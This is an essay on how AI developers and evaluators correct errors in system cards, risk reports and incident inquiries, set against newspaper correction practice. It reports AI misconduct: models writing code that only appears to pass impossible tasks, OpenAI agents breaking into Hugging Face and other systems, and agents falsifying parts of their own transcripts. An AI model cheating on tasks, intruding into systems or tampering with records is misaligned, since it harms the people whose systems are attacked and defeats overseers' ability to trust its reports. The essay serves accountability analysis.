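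The 73% can include questions that were ambiguous rather than wrong, because the researchers accepted a question unchanged only if they saw no serious ambiguity in it. After the revision, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. This is some evidence that the corrections were right, since the models reached the new answers on their own, but it is weakened by the fact that AI models had also helped to propose the corrections.

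The uncertain set is a good idea for any developer handling objections. A company that has to label every objection valid or false will be tempted to call the hard ones false, because false objections require no further work. Publishing the hard ones as unresolved, with the expertise needed to resolve them, gives the right specialist a reason to come forward.

Experts also do better when they have an argument to examine. *DeepFact* (2026) asked experts to verify claims in long AI-written research reports, including some with known answers. Working alone, the experts felt confident but got only 60.8% of these right. Their accuracy rose when they reviewed an AI checker's verdict and reasons, and rose further with better checkers. They also rejected many of the AI's wrong suggestions. So giving reasons for an objection makes it easier to judge correctly as well as more persuasive, and a developer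 that collects only votes loses that benefit.

### Using statistics to choose what experts read

Experts can't reread every test question, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing the ones most worth reviewing. The method starts from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. If a test measures one underlying ability, a model that does well on the rest of the test should be more likely to get any given question right. A question that strong models fail and weak ones pass may therefore be flawed.

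The researchers measured this by calculating how strongly success on each question correlated with success on the others. In a test of a single ability, these correlations should all be positive, so the questions with the lowest average correlations are the most suspicious. The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks and gave reviewers, most of them specialists, the 50 most suspicious questions from each. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) had real flaws. *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), an article from the university's own AI institute, Stanford HAI, reported the 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks, which overstates the method's reliability.

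Some of the flaws were in the scoring. The automatic grader for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". After an earlier revision of that test, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second. A flaw in AIR-Bench, a safety test, was harder to notice. One request used slang to ask for a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, as a character, to see whether models would produce a negative stereotype. Models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds scored better.

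The method uses the pattern of which models disagree with an answer key to help distinguish wrong questions from hard ones. A simple majority isn't enough, because most models may disagree with the key in either case. A person still makes the final decision. The models have to differ from one another, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 of them from at least ten organizations. A developer that has run a private safety test only on its own models won't have enough results, so the method works best on public tests, which outsiders can already examine.

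### Objections written by AI

When AI models began checking scientific papers, most of their objections appeared to be worthless. The usual evidence is SPOT, a benchmark from May 2025. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, then asked ten models to find them. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors (its recall). Only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error (its precision), or about one in 16.

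The precision figure was probably too low even then. SPOT counted a flag as false if it wasn't on its list of errors, which had only about one per paper. The researchers thought other real errors were highly unlikely, but *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports one that was not on the list. It warns that SPOT's precision is not the share of objections that are true. If a paper contains five real errors and SPOT lists one, a perfect checker would find all five but have a precision of only 20%.

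Papers do seem to contain that many. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. After a second run of the model removed the flags it classified as wrong, an average of 4.7 flagged mistakes per paper remained. The researchers checked 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They were judging their own tool, so a stricter reviewer might have confirmed fewer. Still, the result suggests about 1.2 flags per real error, far fewer than the earlier figure of 16.

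The human reviewers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed errors serious enough to affect a result or mislead a typical reader. If a developer's 200 objections followed the same pattern, 166 would be correct and about 54 would be serious. Sorting all 200 would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes each. The checker's labels would help, since it marked 62 of the 86 serious errors as serious. But a developer that read only the objections with that label would miss more than a quarter of the serious ones.

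Newer systems find more errors. Google's Paper Assistant Tool checks each section of a paper at length and then combines the results. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested it on 29 mathematical errors from SPOT. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them, and the full tool found 90%. The researchers used a more lenient grader than SPOT's, so these figures aren't directly comparable with o3's, and they didn't report precision. They also surveyed scientists who had used an earlier version on their own papers, and 56% at one conference and 65% at another said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Authors may be too quick to dismiss criticism of their own work, but one of the tool's most common faults was calling correct proofs wrong.

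*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) is the best current test of how often AI reviewers miss errors and raise false alarms. It tested the systems on 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, using both clean copies and copies with a total of 357 planted errors. The top two systems found 61% and 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics, and 77% and 81% in machine learning. On the clean copies, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. That figure covers only definite claims of error, not vaguer criticisms, and other AI models did much of the judging. Even so, it makes it unlikely that AI-written objections are mostly noise.

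Given the same instructions, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. In astrophysics, for example, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%.

Researchers still measure recall much more often than precision, which can reward models for raising many objections, valid or not. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test on 200 mathematical preprints that doesn't penalise extra reports. GPT-6 Astra raised about 15 issues per paper, while the other models raised between two and seven. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors, explains that it is easy to count how many planted errors a model finds, but experts must check each of its other objections to learn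 how many are valid.

Running a model many times makes it harder to sort valid objections from false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues per run and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs should turn up one critical error on average, among about 100 issues. If the same misunderstanding recurs across runs, it may produce the same false alarm several times, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Agreement between a person and an AI is probably better evidence, since *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs.

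Demonstrations separate valid objections from false alarms better than agreement does. An AI can write code that recalculates a disputed percentage, or give a counterexample to a mathematical claim, and the developer can check either much faster than the AI found it. Asking for a demonstration would remove many false alarms without requiring anyone to judge the sender's trustworthiness.

It would also remove some valid objections, because nobody can demonstrate the effect of something a report leaves out. All the systems tested in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* had trouble detecting omissions. One edited paper no longer said whether the researchers had registered their plan in advance or reported all their measures, so they might have reported only the results that suited them. A system card that doesn't give the number of runs, or doesn't mention a test that went badly, has the same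 kind of fault. An outsider can only ask about the omission, and only the developer knows whether the answer matters.

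## Does the publisher correct, and does the correction reach readers?

Even a proven error stays in print until the publisher corrects it. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon who had been a reporter for nearly 20 years, measured how often newspapers correct their errors.

### What newspapers did with complaints

Maier sent questionnaires to the main sources of 3,600 articles in daily newspapers. About 70% of them replied, according to The Wilson Quarterly, and they listed 2,615 factual errors in total. Maier reported in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that sources had found mistakes in 1,220 stories and that the papers had corrected 23 of those stories, or just under 2%. Slate lists the ten participating papers, including the Miami Herald and the Philadelphia Inquirer. None of them corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

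Part of the explanation is that only about one source in ten had told the paper about the mistake. Many of the rest thought it too small to matter, and others thought a correction would do no good or feared that the paper would retaliate. But complaining made little difference. The papers corrected four of the 130 stories that sources had complained about (3%) and 19 of the other 1,090 (1.7%). With numbers this small, the gap could easily be chance.

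The sources were judging stories in which they appeared, so some of their objections must have been mistaken, but that can't explain much of the result. Even if half of the 1,220 stories had been accurate, the newspapers would have corrected fewer than 4% of the rest.

Whitney's 1986 study of 12 newspapers, which Brookings summarises, found that most papers corrected their errors when they found them. Correction rates can still be low, because editors won't find an error if they don't read the complaint about it or don't believe it. In 2009 the Washington Post's ombudsman, Andy Alexander, found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some of them five years old. Reporters and editors could ignore a request with little consequence. The Post gave 30 editors and staff "remedial training", and the backlog shrank. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as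 many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. So correction rates seem to be low in good part because nobody has the job of dealing with complaints, which a publisher can change.

### A correction far below the error

Philip Meyer, who worked with Maier on newspaper accuracy, described in Nieman Reports what happened when two bloggers accepted a correction. One of them, Tim Porter, had reviewed Meyer's book and called the creator of its central model "Hans" Jurgensmeyer instead of Hal. Meyer wrote to Porter, who added the message to the comments below the review. Six months later the review still had "Hans" near the top, and only readers who read through to the comments could learn the right name.

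The other blogger, John Robinson, had called Meyer "Dr. Meyer", although Meyer had no doctorate. Robinson left the title in and added a bracketed note that Meyer was not a doctor. Meyer thought this made things worse, because it now looked as if Meyer had claimed a false title and Robinson had exposed it.

Meyer quotes a paper by Martin Kuhn, who explained bloggers' habit of leaving errors in place as a form of accountability, since a blogger who silently rewrites a post can hide having been wrong. Meyer's answer was to fix the error in the text and describe it in a note at the end. That serves new readers well but doesn't reach people who read the first version and have no reason to come back.

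### Corrections as bug reports

In May 2009 Rosen proposed that journalists welcome error reports the way programmers do. Nieman Lab's *Corrections are bug reports* (2009) quotes Rosen's argument that programmers are glad when users report a bug because no one can catch every bug before release. Rosen thought journalists treated the person who pointed out an error as a problem, and called this a defect in the profession's culture.

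AI developers ought to find correcting errors easy, since they are software companies. Anthropic, for example, already runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find ways past its models' safeguards. Getting a correction to readers is harder. Users get a software fix with the next update, but a system card is usually a PDF, and copies downloaded before a correction will still contain the error.

On an open-source project's bug tracker, anyone can usually also see the reports that the programmers rejected or haven't got to. Most corrections pages don't show such reports, and a changelog contains only the changes that the publisher decided to make. Anthropic's entries for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5 also omit who found the errors, so nobody can use them to calculate the share of outsiders' complaints that led to a correction, as Maier did for newspapers.

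### A wrong number in the Claude 4 system card

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a test that gave the models programming tasks they couldn't complete, for instance because a necessary file was missing. A model could honestly report that it couldn't finish, or it could cheat by writing code that only appeared to work. Anthropic ran the test once with minimal instructions and once with an added instruction not to cheat.

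According to the original card, Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time with the added instruction and Sonnet 4 cheated 10%. The correct figures were 19% and 7%. The error made the larger model appear to follow the instruction better than the smaller one, when it followed it worse. It also exaggerated how well the instruction worked on Opus 4. Both models cheated about 51% of the time without the instruction, so readers would have concluded that it removed nine-tenths of Opus 4's cheating. The actual reduction was a little under two-thirds, which is a large difference for a company planning to rely on such an instruction.

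Anthropic published the correct numbers on 5 August 2025 in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, and explained the mistake in a footnote to a table. It didn't fix the original Opus 4 card until 2 September, according to that card's changelog. For four weeks, readers of the Opus 4 card saw a figure that Anthropic knew was wrong. The changelog entry gives neither the old figure nor the new one and refers readers to another footnote. The addendum links to an early edition of the card that has no changelog.

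The addendum also corrects a chart in the Claude 4 card. The chart shows results from a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. Anthropic had drawn the scores for two of the test's five criteria incorrectly. The Claude 4 changelog has no entry for this correction, so a reader who assumed the changelog was complete would have learned about the programming test but missed the error in a test of biological risk. The correction didn't change Anthropic's conclusion, because the models still fell well short on both criteria.

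Anthropic wrote that it had found both errors itself. It was repeating the tests on a new model at the time, which is probably how it found them. No outsider could have caught the first error in May without the tasks and the transcripts.

### What goes into a changelog

Later changelogs show a wide range of mistakes, and they differ in whether an outsider could have caught them.

| System card | Mistake | Date of fix | Could an outsider have caught it? |
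|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Cheating rate of 5% instead of 19% | 2 September 2025 | Only after 5 August, by comparing two documents |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Wrong account of which ARC-AGI-1 puzzles the model had trained on | 24 November 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An earlier promise about "frontier models" described as covering all models | 10 February 2026 | Yes, by looking up the promise |
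| Claude Fable 5 | Alignment risk of "low" instead of "very low" in the summary | 25 June 2026 | Yes, because a later section contradicted it |

ARC-AGI-1 is a puzzle test with public sets of training puzzles and test puzzles. Anthropic had written that it trained Opus 4.5 only on the training puzzles, but it had mixed the two sets and trained on both. The reported scores came from a third set that the model hadn't trained on, so they may well have been sound. But to decide how far to trust the scores, readers needed to know how close the training material was to the test, and only Anthropic could tell them.

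The Opus 4.6 entry records a one-word addition. Anthropic had described a promise as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and changed this to "all future frontier models". The new wording is narrower, so it could look like Anthropic was quietly weakening its commitment. Anthropic says the new wording matches its original promise, which anyone can check in the Opus 4.5 card. On the same day, Anthropic also changed a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%.

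The Fable 5 changelog also lists large and small changes together. In its entry for 11 June 2026, Anthropic noted that it had changed British spellings to American ones and, two items later, that it had replaced a safeguard on the product. On 25 June it corrected the summary, which for 16 days had rated the risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions as "low" instead of the intended "very low". In August Anthropic raised its actual estimate to "low", the same rating it had earlier published by mistake.

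OpenAI also publishes dated changelogs like these, which are more informative than many newspaper corrections were. The Wilson Quarterly reports that only 30% of the printed corrections in one study specified when the error had happened, and very few described how it had happened.

Outsiders can check a changelog by comparing saved copies of the document. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published policies, did this for another of Anthropic's models in *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026). It counted 251 altered sentences between 8 and 14 July, nearly all of them differences in spacing, punctuation or page breaks. The one substantive change it identified, an update to a web-browsing test, was listed in Anthropic's changelog. That's reassuring about this card, but a reader looking for a hidden change would have had to search through all 251 alterations.

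### Changing a decision

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with restrictions on several kinds of request. When someone asked about a dangerous area of biology, for example, the system passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. But when someone asked for help building the most advanced AI models, Fable itself would answer, and Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user.

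Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card but hid it from people using the model. Willison (2026), who had helped build the Guardian's expenses sites, reproduced the passage on a blog the next day. In it, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its reason was that it didn't want to speed up other developers whose models might pose the same risks with weaker protection.

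Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came from researchers who usually oppose Anthropic and from safety experts who usually support it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would help people who argue that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

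Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation in a second post. People who can see when they trigger a safeguard can experiment until they get around it, so a visible safeguard has to be stronger and takes longer to build. An invisible one can target fewer requests, which means fewer false positives and an earlier launch. Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, showing users each time this happened.

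The passage was accurate, but the critics objected to the decision it described. A publisher can usually replace a wrong number with the right one, which takes a few hours of editing and causes only some embarrassment. To change a decision, the company has to accept that it chose badly and then alter the product, which may create problems for other people. In this case, Anthropic warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests.

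Anthropic reversed the decision in about a day, but took four weeks to add a cheating rate it already had to the Claude 4 card. The restriction affected paying customers, who complained loudly, while probably very few people noticed the cheating rate. The reversal was also partial, since Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

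The system card now describes the new safeguard, with a note in the changelog that an earlier version was different. This is close to what Meyer wanted from bloggers. But the changelog summarises the change without reprinting the main passage people objected to, so a reader who wants to judge the criticism has to find the old wording somewhere like Willison's blog.

### METR and the missing answer

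The fullest public record of an outside objection and a developer's response concerns one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The independent evaluator METR reviewed the section with access to some unpublished material, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and posted its findings on 8 May.

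Opus 4.6 had scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests were no longer informative, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote in the report that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

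METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic reached that count. Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought the accurate summary was that one participant hadn't answered and 15 had put the chance below 50%.

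A bigger weakness is that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could do the job, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same result, even though 40% is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a number.

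METR had other objections to the survey. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the answers, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. The survey's title and wording made its purpose obvious. METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because software developers had judged this poorly in METR's own experiments. And it thought the question was too narrow, because a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research could speed up AI progress enormously without replacing every researcher.

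METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. By May, METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without a credible report of it automating an important field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Months of safe public use were a fair way to judge whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but they offer little reassurance about the process, because a company doesn't have that evidence when it first decides whether to release a model. The next report could use an equally weak survey to support a conclusion that turns out to be false.

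METR reviewed both the report as it stood on 27 April and the version it expected after Anthropic's revisions. It dropped two objections from the second review because Anthropic planned to disclose the missing answer and add the omitted word "modest" to its description of the software improvements in the survey question. Four objections that METR rated significant and three minor ones remained. The revision would make Anthropic's description of the survey accurate, but it would not make the survey stronger evidence.

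Having both versions is also useful because the updated review alone would have reported no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and the public might never have heard about the miscount. METR advises readers to use the original.

It's less clear that the correction reached the public report. METR's post describes the changes as expected, and a later copy of the post has the same wording. METR (2026) had used almost the same sentence in March about its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR promised a further review if the final text contained anything that would affect its opinion, but readers have to compare editions of the report to find out whether Anthropic made the two small fixes. A short note from either organization would make that comparison unnecessary.

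The exchange was also slow. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and published nine weeks after it started. By then Anthropic had released the more capable Mythos Preview, which neither the February section nor METR's review covered.

### Why a publisher would bother

Emerson Stone, a former CBS News executive quoted by Brookings, thought broadcasters rarely corrected errors unless the error was too prominent to ignore, there was a public commotion, or "someone important complained". The Fable 5 reversal closely fits that description.

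Worry about reputation can also discourage corrections. MediaPost's *When The Press Slips Up* reports an experiment with 2,862 participants in which corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the news outlet. An AI developer that records every mistake may therefore look more careless than one that records none. National Public Radio probably wasn't making more errors in the month when its corrections page filled up. To compare changelogs fairly, readers would need to know how hard each company looks for mistakes.

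Competition gives developers a stronger motive to correct problems, but mainly those that customers care about. A researcher who gets deliberately poor answers from Fable can switch to another company's model. Few customers will switch because of a badly designed staff survey. Rivals have an interest in exposing inflated test scores, and their staff have the skill to do it, as Meta's researchers showed with SWE-bench Verified. Rivals have less reason to attack weak safety arguments if their own are no better.

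Newspapers also face the threat of libel suits, but libel law protects people whom a story has wronged, and a misreported refusal rate doesn't defame anyone. For AI companies, the closest equivalent may be liability for misleading investors, which a company can face when it sells shares. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5. Nothing shows that this affected the apology, but a company preparing to list has more to lose from being caught in a false statement.

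### Old figures in circulation

A correction to the original document often doesn't reach the copies. Cosgrove, Norelli and Putnam, in *Setting the Record Straight*, examined how four large news database companies handled well-known cases of plagiarism and fabrication. In most cases the databases had neither attached a correction to the original story nor linked to one. These scandals had made national news, so the databases are unlikely to have handled ordinary mistakes better.

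Anthropic's survey result spread in the same way. SmarterX, a company that writes about AI for marketers, told its readers that none of the 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. SmarterX was repeating what Anthropic had published, but it lost more of the detail, since people who put the chance "below 50%" may well have believed the model could do it. Correcting the count in Anthropic's report would not change SmarterX's article, and its readers would have no reason to look for METR's review.

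Even a prominent disclosure may get less attention than another in the same document. Anthropic revealed in its next risk report, published on 14 August, that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage led instead with the risk estimate that had risen to "low".

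Test scores are especially easy to copy without their corrections, because a number in a table seldom comes with the date or edition of its source. Epoch's repair of FrontierMath raised every model's score, so a table that mixes results from before and after June 2026 will make the newer entries look better than they are. Developers also copy figures from one another. Anthropic said in the Fable 5 card that its numbers for other companies' models generally came from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. If one of those companies later corrects a score, the card will keep the old one until somebody at Anthropic notices.

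## Incident reports and evidence that stays inside the company

Outsiders can sometimes check a test score by repeating the test, but nobody can check an incident report that way. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, tens of thousands of agents were working at the same time, and what happened depended on what a few of them came across. A second run would produce a different incident or none. Anyone checking OpenAI's account therefore needs the records, most of which are on OpenAI's computers.

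Companies also have stronger reasons to keep these records private than to hide test questions. Logs of a break-in can contain passwords and reveal unfixed security flaws, and a model's recorded reasoning can help rivals work out how its developer trained it.

Being frank is legally risky too, because a company facing a lawsuit or possible charges has to assume that opposing lawyers will read whatever it admits. On 3 August, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also worries outside researchers who test models. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the break-in in late September. It asked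 a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

More readers can't make up for missing records. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published on 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Its summary describes the attacker as "an OpenAI model". A month later, three investigators who had seen OpenAI's internal records reported that about 700 agents had taken part. The security chiefs had the expertise, but they could not have counted the agents from the companies' public statements.

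### The terms of the inquiry

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen and didn't vouch for.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out its terms in unusual detail. On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the material the investigators read was from 7 July or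 later.

All seven questions are about the agents and the test. The agreement ruled out questions about OpenAI's conduct, such as how well its safeguards had worked, whether it had investigated properly and whether its planned fixes would help. It also ruled out questions about how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but the investigators accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the arrangement. It also commented on the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", and the investigators made changes in response.

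The investigators put a one-sentence statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes a cut. They could not have written that sentence if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them describe the cut. Readers therefore learn whether the hidden cuts matter without learning what was in them, though they have to trust the investigators' view of what is important. The cuts described in the report include details of how OpenAI had trained the main model. OpenAI also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

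Shortly before the inquiry began, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation would need. The table compares that list, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the investigators got.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents |
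| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The investigators lost access to the main model, so they couldn't put it in similar situations, change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour returned. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had shut it down after the incident. The shutdown was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test the explanations for the behaviour.

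### What the return visits changed

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board the agents had used to communicate. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two days that week and two more in the middle of the month.

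The early transcripts were a skewed sample because OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the break-in. That search was likely to miss agents doing other things, including whatever had led up to the attack. After the second visit, the investigators warned that they probably had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

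The investigators then tested whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If a set contains 90% of the activity, a sample of 100 will usually give a figure within about six percentage points of the true one, so the investigators were very unlikely to mistake 90% for 30%. The method assumes that the copy of the board, which OpenAI also supplied, was complete.

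The extra data changed the findings substantially. All the charts and most of the analysis in the published report come from the third visit. Until then, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that often appeared in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, but it turned out to be an agent's name. They also discovered that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which were the inquiry's main evidence. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during the last visit.

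If the inquiry had stopped after two days as planned, the public would have received a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for responding to the investigators' objections, but it didn't have to, and a company with more to hide could have published the draft after the second day.

### Analysis by a model that took part

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), so three people couldn't read them in six days. The three used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had run about 5% of the agents in the incident, for most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check.

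Wijk and colleagues warned that their reliance on Sol could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*), and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators had caught errors that had gone unnoticed for some time, and expected that others remained. Sol often sided with the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

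Reading everything by hand wasn't realistic. A better option was to run a different developer's model on a sample of the same transcripts and compare its account with Sol's. OpenAI was unlikely to send confidential records to a rival's servers, but it could have run an open model on its own machines. Hugging Face had done this in July, after the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack logs. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, and kept all the data in-house.

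### A good precedent or a bad one?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the inquiry to a plane crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

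The comparison is partly fair. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the events OpenAI described at Black Hat, a security conference. In early July the company deleted the agents' earlier messages while dealing with an outage, so some of the evidence was gone. But the deletion happened before the break-in, and OpenAI encrypted the main model rather than destroying it, so a later inquiry could still examine it. The comparison also leaves out how much the evidence improved between visits.

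Davi Ottenheimer, a security blogger, made a different criticism in *METR DFIR Role* (2026), writing that policymakers had "received a claim and no artifact to replay". The same is true of nearly every reader of the report. Someone who doubts that 700 agents took part can't count them, because the transcripts are still at OpenAI. The investigators describe their methods in detail, which helps readers judge how much to trust the number but doesn't let them reproduce it.

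The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". Although no US law required it to, OpenAI had brought them in while its own investigation was still going on, answered their questions, and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

In a footnote, though, Wijk and colleagues disclosed a reason to discount the praise. METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators had worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that these concerns had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Such concerns are more likely to influence praise for the host than to change a count of agents, so the "excellent precedent" remark is probably the least trustworthy part of the report.

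David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups like METR get access at the company's discretion and want to stay on good terms with it. He wanted dozens of people with no such relationship to have as much time and access as they needed. It would be hard to find dozens of people who can read these records and have no ties to the industry, but a review could still include many more than three.

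Cotra partly agreed. After the report came out, she wrote that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering to bring in outside investigators. So the two sides mostly disagree about how to describe an inquiry that was better than nothing. OpenAI's decision to let outsiders in is worth copying, but the precedent could do harm if other companies also copy the two-day visit and the list of forbidden questions, because they could then call an inquiry independent after offering very little.

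### What Hugging Face's account let outsiders check

Hugging Face had records of its own, which is rare in an AI incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, when the company didn't yet know whose model had attacked it and so had no reason to accuse or protect OpenAI. Later that month, the company published a technical timeline of about 17,600 actions, which it reconstructed from its server logs and from records it recovered from an outside system the agents had used.

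The timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI hadn't published exact dates yet. The dates also show that the period covered by the METR and Redwood inquiry included the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's cut-off of 13 July comes after the last action that Hugging Face recovered.

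However, OpenAI kept the agents' attack on its own systems out of the inquiry, though according to Willison's timeline that attack continued until 19 July. The investigators therefore examined only the part of the incident for which another company had logs, and OpenAI investigated the rest alone. There may be an innocent explanation, since the attack on Hugging Face was the one that had harmed somebody else. But outside investigators are most useful when only the company under investigation has records, as was the case with the attack on OpenAI's systems.

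Hugging Face could also have contradicted OpenAI's story of how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, because Hugging Face took part in the exchange OpenAI describes. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. Readers can also compare smaller details. Willison's timeline puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The difference is probably trivial, and may come from a time zone or a loosely dated entry, but a reader with only one account wouldn't notice it.

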